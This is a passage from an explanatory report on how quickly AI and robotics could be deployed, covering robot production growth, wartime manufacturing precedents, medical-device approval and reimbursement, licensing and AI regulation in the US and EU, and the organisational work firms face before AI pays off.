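$$T = d \times \log_2 \frac{N_1}{N_0}$$

where $d$ is the time it takes to double. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If factories double the stock every year, that takes ten years. If each doubling takes three years, it takes thirty.

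Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly the output of each kind of robot doubled between 2022 and 2025. The last column of the table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take at the same pace.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 27 |
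| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 35 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 81 |

The first row is the least reliable. Doubling production is easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and Denain and Rivière note that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. That demand will run out unless the robots become useful. The world also has fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so the stock must double more than three times to reach a million.

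Factories would also have to replace robots that wear out. If a robot lasts three years, maintaining a billion of them takes 333 million new ones a year, nearly four times the number of cars the world makes. But at 80 kilograms each, those robots would together weigh only about a fifth as much as a year's cars.

### The case for fast growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster path in *The industrial explosion* (2025). In its first stage, AI directs people who do the physical work. For example, an accountant might manage much of a rewiring job if an AI watched through a camera and explained each step. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

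A tenfold increase in physical output looks high. If physical tasks take up 35% of working hours, moving everyone to them full time would not quite triple the hours spent on them. Output per hour would also have to rise about 3.5-fold through better management and better use of equipment, even though many of the workers would be beginners.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. A rich country's buildings and equipment are worth roughly three years of its output, so even an economy that reinvested all its output would take about three years to double them. To double them in one year, each machine would have to produce about three times as much, for example by running all night in plants that now work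 a single shift. Doubling in a year would be easier for a separate robot economy that built no houses or shops.

Doublings could also speed up as the robots gain experience. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, ten would take about four and a half years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss weekly doublings, along with a third stage in which machines assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has built such machines, so that stage is far more speculative than the second.

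All of this requires AI that can control a body. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since operating one from a distance is remote work. That may be true, but clumsy hands and short battery life would still limit today's robots, even with a person controlling them remotely.

Todd suggests that car factories could be converted to make robots. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted plants could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make roughly 850 million a year, and he thinks this might take less than five years. Without the car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion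 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

A reader of Todd's article objected that factories are rarely the bottleneck. A car plant depends on several tiers of suppliers that fill the surrounding region, and robot joints must be made much more precisely than car bodies. The numbers for reducers support this objection. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production, and a converted car plant would have no machines for making them.

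*AI 2027* also relies on converted car factories. In the scenario, the leading AI company buys some of them, governments set up special economic zones with little red tape, and robot production is on track to reach a million a month by mid-2028. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years, which would delay the robots too.

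Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, went further in a comment on the forum version of Todd's article, *How quickly could robots scale up*. He guessed that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from a million a year, output would have to double every five weeks, but even a fast new factory takes six months to build. Growth that fast would require production methods that don't exist yet, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to invent some.

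Some sceptics also forecast fast growth. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the more cautious debater expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Growing from 1,000 robots to a billion in that time would mean doubling every 6 to 12 months, at least as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories. The two sides disagree more about when a prototype good enough to replace a human worker will arrive.

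### Aircraft production in the Second World War

People who expect a rapid build-up often point to American aircraft production during the Second World War.

| Year | US military aircraft built | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.9 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 |

Aircraft output rose about 46-fold in five years, doubling every 11 months on average. Production expanded even more than the number of aircraft did, because heavy bombers replaced many of the light aircraft. But growth was fastest while the industry was small and had nearly stopped by 1944.

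The United States had unusual advantages. About one worker in six was unemployed in 1939, and many factories were running below capacity. French and British orders had started the expansion before the country entered the war. The government then paid for most of the new aircraft plants and signed contracts that covered the makers' costs plus a fee, so companies didn't have to worry about being left with unwanted factories. In February 1942 it stopped civilian car production, which freed workers, steel and some highly skilled engineers.

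Car makers' experience helped them build aircraft less than many people had hoped. Few of the specialised machines on a car line could make aircraft parts. Ford built a new plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, to produce the B-24, a bomber that Consolidated had designed and was already making in San Diego. Consolidated relied on skilled workers to fill in what its drawings left out. Ford's assembly line needed complete drawings, so its engineers had to redraw thousands of parts. Ford also made hard steel dies suited to long runs of identical parts, but the air force kept changing the design. Construction began in 1941, but the plant finished only a few dozen bombers in 1942 and didn't reach its goal of one an hour until 1944.

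Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after several such shocks. Growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge sums of government money. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor after the shock was 1.4 to 2.2 times what it had been before.

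If demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, this history suggests production of 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière get lower numbers when they estimate from factories and parts instead. They consider 1.5 million to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 million to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. All of these estimates are well above that of the market research firm IDC (2026), which forecasts about 510,000 in 2030 without assuming a surge in demand.

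Even 10 million robots a year would add little to the billions of people who do physical work. But the estimates leave out robots that build robots, and they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion.

### What AI could speed up

Building factories is a fairly small obstacle. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory, with 40,000 people to build them and at most 120,000 to run them. AI could help most with the work around construction, by designing production lines, finding suppliers, spotting clashes between contractors and training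 staff.

Machine tools, the machines that cut and grind metal parts, are harder to multiply because making them takes other machine tools. Production can still grow quickly when the need is urgent. American output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, then fell to about $500 million by 1944, once the war plants were equipped. AI could design simpler gears or find ways to make them on ordinary machines, but somebody would still have to run a new gear under load for months to find out how fast it wears.

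New mines are slower still, typically taking more than 15 years from discovery to production, including years of exploration, permitting and financing. AI may find ore faster and help engineers get more metal out of existing mines. It can also look for substitutes, such as motors without rare-earth magnets, though these are usually heavier. Steel won't be a problem for the robots themselves, since even a billion of them would weigh only about 4% as much as the steel the world makes in a year. It could still be a problem for the factories, power stations and roads that a robot economy would build.

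Investors fear a fall in orders like the one machine-tool makers saw after 1942. A company that builds a reducer factory for 10 million robots a year loses most of its money if customers buy only one million. TSMC is cautious about building chip factories for the same reason. In November 2025, China's planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies making similar machines. Better forecasts from AI would help only a little, because much of the uncertainty is about how good AI will become. A government could again offer guaranteed orders, which worked in 1940.

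Permits depend on politics too. AI can prepare an environmental study in days, though a study of a river may need a full year of measurements, and AI can't make the neighbours agree to a mine. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments may have an advantage in an industrial explosion. China's short construction times and dominance in robot parts would add to that advantage, even if the United States had better AI.

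## How law, licensing and safety approval slow deployment

Governments can hold up a use of AI much as they can hold up a mine or a data centre. Five kinds of rule cause most of the delay:

- A regulator may have to approve a product before anyone can sell it, as with drugs, aircraft and medical devices.
- Professional licences reserve some tasks for people, however well a machine does them.
- Liability rules determine who pays for a mistake, and buyers hesitate when the answer is unclear.
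- Privacy and procurement rules limit what data developers can use and what public bodies can buy.
- Governments have recently begun to control which AI models companies can release, and when.

Privacy rules mostly slow the work of adapting AI to particular workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that regulations can limit what a hospital shares with outside companies, so a developer may have to learn the same lesson separately at each one.

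Government procurement decisions can quickly shut a supplier out of a market. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Contractors could still buy from Anthropic's competitors, so the label probably had more effect on which company's AI they used than on how much AI they used.

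### An eye test on its way to the clinic

LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software to read images without a doctor's review, the first such authorisation for AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. In the main trial, with 900 patients, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

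| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in primary care clinics | January to July 2017 | About 6 months |
| FDA review | January to April 2018 | 3 months |
| Wait for a billing code | April 2018 to January 2021 | 33 months |
| Wait for a national Medicare price | January 2021 to January 2022 | 12 months |
| Routine use | Still rare at the end of 2023 | At least 24 months |

It took 15 months from the start of the trial to the end of the review. Getting a fixed national price from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, took another 45 months. Medicare normally bases prices on staff time and equipment, a method that did not suit software that does the main part of the work. Officials eventually used the price of a different eye-care service. The national payment is about $40 a test, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025).

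Between 2021 and 2023, clinics billed for this type of AI test in only 3,440 of 154,136 eye-imaging visits by diabetic patients, or 2.2%. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its product, but a clinic can have the software and hardly use it. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5% of the diabetic patients had their eyes imaged at all, which is a bigger problem because the AI can't help patients whose eyes are never photographed.

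Uptake can be much faster after a product gets a billing code. An AI service that checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart got its code in January 2023. By the end of that year it had reached almost 40,000 Medicare patients, and only one other AI service had reached more since 2018. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* attributes this largely to a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group. A trial isn't routine use, but the case suggests that a large organisation can introduce a product it wants within a year.

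### Old statistics and a failed alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that where mistakes could do serious harm, the spread of AI lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 tools that predict what a person will do and help to decide how to treat them. Examples include tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most use regression, a statistical method many decades old, with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex machine-learning methods are rare, and none of the tools uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

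The list is good evidence that these tools use old methods, but weaker evidence of why. People's lives are hard to predict, and with only a few facts about each person, a complex model may do little better than a simple one. An agency might then keep the simple model even if safety didn't matter. Medicine is at least as dangerous and more heavily regulated, yet most FDA-approved AI devices use deep learning, according to *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Deep learning became dominant only after 2012, so medical imaging lagged by years rather than decades. Language models have taken longer to arrive, and no approved device used one as of July 2025.

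The essay's other main example is the Epic tool that missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so the tool looked accurate in tests on past records partly because it relied on what doctors already knew. In practice, a warning is useful only before the doctor acts. The tool also raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. More than half of American hospitals had deployed it, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

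Epic had not put the tool through FDA approval, and the tool spread quickly because hospitals already used Epic's record system. The case is therefore a strong argument that dangerous uses should spread slowly, but poor evidence that they spread slowly in practice.

### Approved devices that few patients encounter

The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024 and a record 331 in 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* and MedTech Dive. The agency's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 96% of the devices on an earlier version came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a new kind of device, such as LumineticsCore, has to supply evidence that the device itself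 is safe and effective.

Abulibdeh and colleagues think the FDA's 510(k) route is too easy. Of the 1,357 AI devices they examined, they could link only 34 to registered clinical trials. Just three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival. The other devices may still work well, and the FDA sees some evidence that the public doesn't. But a hospital that can't tell whether a product helps its patients has little reason to pay for it, so light testing may slow adoption even if it speeds up approval.

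Insurance records show that few patients encountered these devices. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8,272 of 16 million privately insured American adults, about one in 1,900, received a separately billed AI service between 2018 and 2023. One service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, accounted for three quarters of the use. Uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace there would be roughly 43,000 in 2026, still one for every few hundred adults in the study.

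These figures are too low as a measure of all medical AI, because they leave out software that comes with a scanner or that a hospital pays for itself. They are low partly because insurers rarely pay for AI separately. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* counted only two machine-learning products with a permanent billing code, when the FDA had authorised around a thousand.

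Approval is no longer the main bottleneck for medical devices that resemble earlier ones. It could become the main bottleneck again for a general-purpose AI doctor, because there is no equivalent earlier product and no trial could cover every kind of question it could answer.

### Work that the law keeps for people

About a fifth of American jobs require a licence or certificate, according to Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026). Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) puts the figure at one in four. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, lists other work that the law reserves for people. American freight trains need a crew of two, whereas some in Europe run with one. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI has summarised all the evidence. Airliners need two pilots although software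 does much of the flying, and company officers must personally certify financial filings.

Amdahl's law applies wherever a rule requires a person to make a decision. If the law requires a doctor to spend two minutes checking a diagnosis that used to take ten, AI can't make the doctor more than five times as productive. The check may also become a formality, in which case the law preserves a job without making anyone safer.

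Laws that reserve work for people could have a large effect on the whole economy. If the law kept a fifth of all work for people and AI did the rest for free, the weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.3 implies that output would double if workers stayed in their jobs and rise tenfold if everyone moved into the reserved work. But licensing also obstructs that move, because a displaced office worker may need years of training to become a nurse or an electrician. The true limit is looser, since a licence rarely reserves every task in a job.

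Some states are restricting the use of AI while others are allowing more of it. In 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work, and Nevada passed similar restrictions. According to Rinehart, seven states passed laws in the past year that require a person to take part in decisions about insurance coverage or payment. Utah allows mental health chatbots under disclosure and privacy rules, and in early 2026 it began a trial in which AI renews some routine prescriptions. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, which makes it easier for technology companies to sell legal services there. Lawyers remain responsible for the legal work.

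Existing licensing rules can also apply to new technology. A federal court upheld a North Carolina rule that treats a drone operator's maps and models as surveying, which only licensed surveyors may do. In law, Americans can usually represent themselves in court and file papers that a chatbot drafted, so Rinehart goes too far in arguing that even a superintelligent lawyer would be of little use when a human one has to file the motion. Reserving legal tasks for licensed lawyers matters more for companies and for people who want someone else to take responsibility.

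Licensing also has defenders. Pasquale and Vaheesan, in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, argue that the campaign against it undermines important social aims and distracts from bigger problems in the labour market. But the people who judge whether a machine is safe enough may also be its competitors. For example, Jankowski points out in *AI Workers Slowed by Law* that doctors run the state medical boards that would have to certify an AI primary-care worker.

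### Europe postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named the Act as one of the laws that limit how fast AI is adopted for dangerous uses.

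Those duties still don't apply at the end of 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start date for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, according to National Law Review. AI inside products such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles has until August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the dates moved because the technical standards, the systems for checking compliance and the official guidance weren't ready. Any slowing so far must come from companies preparing for the rules, or holding back because they don't know what the standards will require.

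Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The July amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### America's voluntary licensing

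On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's use in hacking, and described the problem as narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends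 Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls in this way. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, after the department relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

OpenAI soon followed the government's wishes without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto" licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He repeats the argument in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, and asks which models the framework covers and who has seen it. The administration finalised the framework in August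 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The description seems fair. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorised. But a company that has just watched the government shut off a competitor's best models has good reason to comply without going to court.

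The measured delays, 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI, are very short compared with the nine years or so that American firms might take to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and both companies' older models remained on sale. Uncertainty could slow adoption more, because a business that has built its work around one model now has to plan for suddenly losing it, and foreign businesses have more reason to worry. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese companies, which would slow the spread of American AI more than the spread of AI in general.

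### Who would ask for protection

*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum from soon after ChatGPT's release, predicted that professionals would lead the resistance to AI. Lawyers, doctors and writers could try ChatGPT at home and see the threat to their jobs, and they have much closer ties to legislators and civil servants than truck drivers do. The post predicted that they would seek bans on AI in certain professions, more licensing, and liability for the companies that make the models.

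Small groups often win contests over regulation because each member has more at stake. Suppose a ban on AI legal advice costs each of 130 million American households $100 a year and earns each of 1.3 million lawyers an extra $10,000. Both totals are $13 billion, but a lawyer will write letters, donate and vote to protect $10,000, while few households will notice the $100.

A commenter replied that AI promises gains to nearly everyone, that the United States fears falling behind China, and that technology companies can block a new law by winning over any one of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. The post's author answered that agencies can stretch powers they already have, as they did to ban evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The export controls of June 2026 fit that prediction well, although their stated purpose was security, not protecting jobs. The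 eviction ban is a weaker example, because the Supreme Court struck it down after about a year.

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that AI progress regulates itself, because faster progress creates stronger resistance. If AI takes over familiar work within a couple of years, people have no time to retrain or move, and politicians gain votes by promising to stop it. Leicht contrasts weaving, where sudden automation led to violent uprisings, with farming, where slower change gave people time to find work in the cities. A government that ignored the anger would lose those votes to its opponents, so he doubts that even a race with China would prevent a crackdown on AI.

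Weaving supports only half of this argument, because the backlash was fierce but hardly slowed the machines. In Britain, textile workers known as Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and the government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The number of power looms rose from roughly 2,400 in 1813 to 100,000 in 1833, doubling every three to four years. Unlike most of those weavers, however, today's lawyers and office workers can vote.

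Taxi drivers had votes, political allies and a licensing system, but still lost much of their protection. Uber began operating in many cities without taxi licences in the early 2010s, and by the time officials tried to stop it, many passengers wanted it to stay. A New York taxi permit that had sold for about $1 million in 2014 was worth less than a quarter of that a few years later. American dockworkers, by contrast, have kept fully automated terminals out of East Coast ports, and a contract they won in 2025 extends the ban to 2030.

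The difference seems to be that passengers could switch to Uber one at a time, whereas a shipping company has to use a port that the union can close. AI that gives advice directly to the public is more like Uber, while AI that performs surgery or represents a company in court is more like the port because it needs an institution's consent. Leicht accepts that consumer products can bypass resistance, but thinks people will want trusted institutions involved when their money or health is at stake.

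### When rules give way

Rules can change quickly when delay does obvious harm. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation of their Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later, whereas an ordinary review takes most of a year. The FDA shortened the review but still required the main evidence, which was a large trial and about two months of safety data for a typical participant. A federal law also protected the makers from most lawsuits.

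Video appointments are a closer parallel to AI, because the technology had been available for years. In March 2020, Medicare began to pay for them in patients' homes across the country, and many states relaxed the requirement that a doctor be licensed where the patient lives. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020. Patients also wanted to stay home during the pandemic, so the rule changes don't explain the whole increase, but the old rules had clearly been a large part of the obstacle. It took an emergency to change them, and the loss from adopting AI a few years late is much less visible than a pandemic.

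Without an emergency, change may begin in the most permissive places, as driverless taxis did in Arizona before they spread to other states. Utah's prescription trial could lead other states to follow if it goes well. Software can be used across borders, and doctors can consult a chatbot privately without anyone approving it as a medical device. But hospitals and courts can't relocate, so most patients and litigants will have to wait for their own state to act.

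Some rules may speed up adoption, such as those that settle who pays for mistakes. Regulators face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma", because if they act early they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof they may leave people exposed to harm. A liability rule needs less foresight than a list of technical requirements. The maker of the LumineticsCore eye test accepts liability for it by contract, so a clinic takes on less legal risk by using it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as exceptional, and the test's low use shows that accepting liability isn't enough on its own. The arrangement also suits a narrow product, whose errors a company can count in a trial and insure against, much better than a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

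## What organisations must change before AI pays

A company can buy access to a capable model in minutes. It then has to find uses for the model, connect it to data, write down what its staff know, check the results, reassign work and change who makes decisions.

### Inside one firm

A building supplies wholesaler with 200 staff might want AI to handle complaints about late or damaged deliveries. It must first choose this use from hundreds of possible ones. A trial takes a few days, but the firm can't tell whether it worked without knowing how long complaints take to handle now and what they cost, which few firms measure. The firm then has to wait for a budget meeting.

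To answer a complaint about damaged goods, an AI agent needs the order, the delivery record, the customer's contract and photographs of the damage. These are probably stored in several systems, one of which belongs to a haulage company. A programmer using AI might connect the systems in a week, but agreeing on permissions takes longer. An agent that can read every customer's account could leak customers' data, and one that can issue refunds could issue the wrong ones, so the IT manager, the lawyers and the haulage company all want to be consulted.

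The firm's official rule is that customers must report damage within 48 hours. In practice, the clerks give regular customers a week and never argue with a builder who is about to place a large order. Nobody has written this down, and the clerks don't all follow the same custom. Someone has to interview the clerks and settle the differences, and the clerks may hold back if they think they are training their replacement.

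To check the AI's work, the wholesaler needs a set of old complaints with agreed answers and a rule for which new complaints go to a person. Rare problems take time to appear. If one complaint in 500 involves an injury and the firm gets 1,000 complaints a month, it sees only about two such cases a month and needs about a year to learn how the AI handles them.

Suppose the AI can eventually handle 70% of complaints. The clerks are left with the hardest 30%, which some of them can't do and others don't want to do. Retraining takes months, and so does waiting for people to leave.

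Finally, a manager has always signed off refunds above £100. If refunds handled by AI still wait three days for that signature, customers will hardly notice a difference. Dropping the signature would save far more time than the AI did, but the manager would have to give up some control and someone else would have to take the blame when a refund is wrong. AI can write the connecting code and interview the clerks, but the owners have to decide who is responsible.

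### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this work distorts productivity statistics. A new general-purpose technology needs a great deal of investment in training, procedures and reorganisation. Accountants and statisticians record the purchase of a computer as an investment, but they treat most of the other work as a running cost. A firm therefore looks less productive than it is while it makes these investments, and more productive than it is once they pay off.

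Suppose the wholesaler's 200 staff bring in £20 million a year after the cost of the goods, or £100,000 each, and this just covers the firm's other costs. For two years, 20 of them work on the AI project instead of their usual jobs. In the second year, the half-finished system makes the other 180 staff 5% more productive. In the third, the project is complete, and all 200 are back in their usual jobs and 20% more productive than at the start.

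| Year | Staff on the project | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £20.0m | £0 | – | – |
| 1 | 20 | £18.0m | £2.0m | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | £18.9m | £2.0m | −5.5% | +1% |
| 3 | 0 | £24.0m | £0 | +20% | +12% |

The last two columns compare each year with year 0. In the final column, the project counts as output while staff are building it and as an input once the firm uses it. A year's use of the system costs about 35% of what the firm spent on it, to cover wear and a normal return. In year 3 that is £1.4 million, so the firm gets £24 million of output from £21.4 million of inputs, a gain of 12% rather than the 20% it would be without counting the system as an input.

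The firm loses £3.1 million of output in the first two years and gains £4 million a year afterwards, so it breaks even after about two years and nine months. Firms in a survey covered by TechRound expected a similar wait, 28 months on average, before AI's value exceeded its upfront cost, though most also said that AI was already raising their revenue.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from stock prices, since investors value a company's procedures and skills even when these don't appear in its accounts. After they adjusted for investment connected with computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

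The weakness of the theory is that a useless project also begins with a dip. If the wholesaler's system never worked, the first year would look the same, and optimists could still call the loss an investment. Researchers have to follow firms for years to tell a useless project from a worthwhile one.

### American manufacturers

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and co-authors including Brynjolfsson, measures how adopting AI affects manufacturers' productivity. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to collect data from tens of thousands of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points at firms that adopted AI. But the firms that expect the most from AI tend to adopt it first, which hides part of the loss. After correcting for this, the paper estimates a short-run loss of around 60 percentage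 points.

That second number is too large to be typical, since few factories could survive it. Estimates corrected in this way also tend to apply only to firms whose decision was a close call. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the same firms held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which fits a costly reorganisation.

Older businesses suffered most of the losses. Some of their plants dropped structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets, which accounts for roughly a third of these businesses' losses. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, as the J-curve predicts. But this comparison includes only firms that survived, so the average early adopter may have done less well than it suggests.

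The study ends before ChatGPT's release and covers AI in production, such as systems that inspect parts or predict when a machine will fail. An office can try a chatbot without stopping a production line, so its dip should be much smaller. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported neither a dip nor a gain, though many of their firms may not have started to reorganise.

### What British firms say is in the way

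*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, asked firms about barriers to adopting AI. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April, then spoke to 50 of them at length. The sample covers private firms with at least five employees, of which 32% used AI, twice the share a year earlier.

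The most common barrier was limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for the business. In *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026), 67% of firms using AI and 78% of those planning to use it named this barrier. Among firms that didn't use AI, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. These answers mostly concern the first step, finding a use for AI. Firms that haven't found one can't yet know how hard the later steps are.

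The results so far are modest. Half of the firms using AI reported higher productivity, 24% reported lower costs, 9% reported higher costs, and 64% saw no immediate financial effect. Only 14% of businesses considered AI highly or critically important to their operations.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) has the best figures on timing, from the survey's first wave in spring 2025. Among firms that had adopted AI, 71% had considered it for about a year beforehand. Some of these may have decided within weeks, because firms answered to the nearest year and one year was the shortest answer reported. Among firms planning to adopt tools that write or process text, 48% expected to do so within 12 months. Among those planning to adopt agents, 24% expected to do so within 12 months and another 24% expected to need more than two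 years, although only 50 firms answered that question.

In the first wave, very small firms tended to try a tool and see what happened, while medium-sized and large ones often wanted a calculation of the return. One hotel and catering manager said the owner would probably approve a £50,000 purchase that saved £100,000 over two years. This rule is sensible, but it favours uses with predictable savings, such as doing an existing task more cheaply, over a reorganisation whose benefits nobody can calculate in advance.

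Among firms using AI, the share that said it had raised their employees' productivity fell from 56% in 2025 to half in 2026. Many of the 2026 users had only just started, so the small fall may reflect the J-curve. It could equally mean that the firms with the most to gain adopted first.

Firms' checking of AI output has not kept pace with their use of AI. Saxton (2026) reports in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* that the share of AI-using firms that check its output fell from 84% to 81%, and that 8% of medium-sized firms did no checking at all. Most firms in the long interviews had no written policy on AI. This makes adoption faster in the short run, but it also means that many firms have put off one of the steps they would need to take before trusting AI with anything important.

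Larger companies have different problems. Digiworld's *AI initiatives in UK businesses* describes a survey of 500 British decision-makers for Snowflake, in which respondents named a lack of skilled staff, poor data and departments that don't work together. Only 19% named the technology itself. Snowflake sells products for organising data, so it benefits when companies worry about their data, but the government's survey also puts skills ahead of everything else.

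### Twenty steps at 99%

Checking matters because small error rates compound over a long job. If a process has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds with probability $p^n$. If each of twenty steps is right 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$), so almost one job in five contains a mistake.

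| Each step is right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Multiplying the success rates of each step can understate how often an agent completes a task correctly, because it may notice a mistake at step 7 and correct it at step 8. A clerk who gets each step right 99% of the time also gets through 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. But firms have spent decades building checks for the mistakes clerks make, such as a tired clerk who may type a figure twice, and they don't yet know what to look for in an agent's work.

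If a check catches nine errors in ten at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate of the 20-step process rises from 82% to 98%. AI can do some of this checking. But a second copy of the same model may miss the same things as the first, so a person would probably have to find the remaining errors.

### Whole projects

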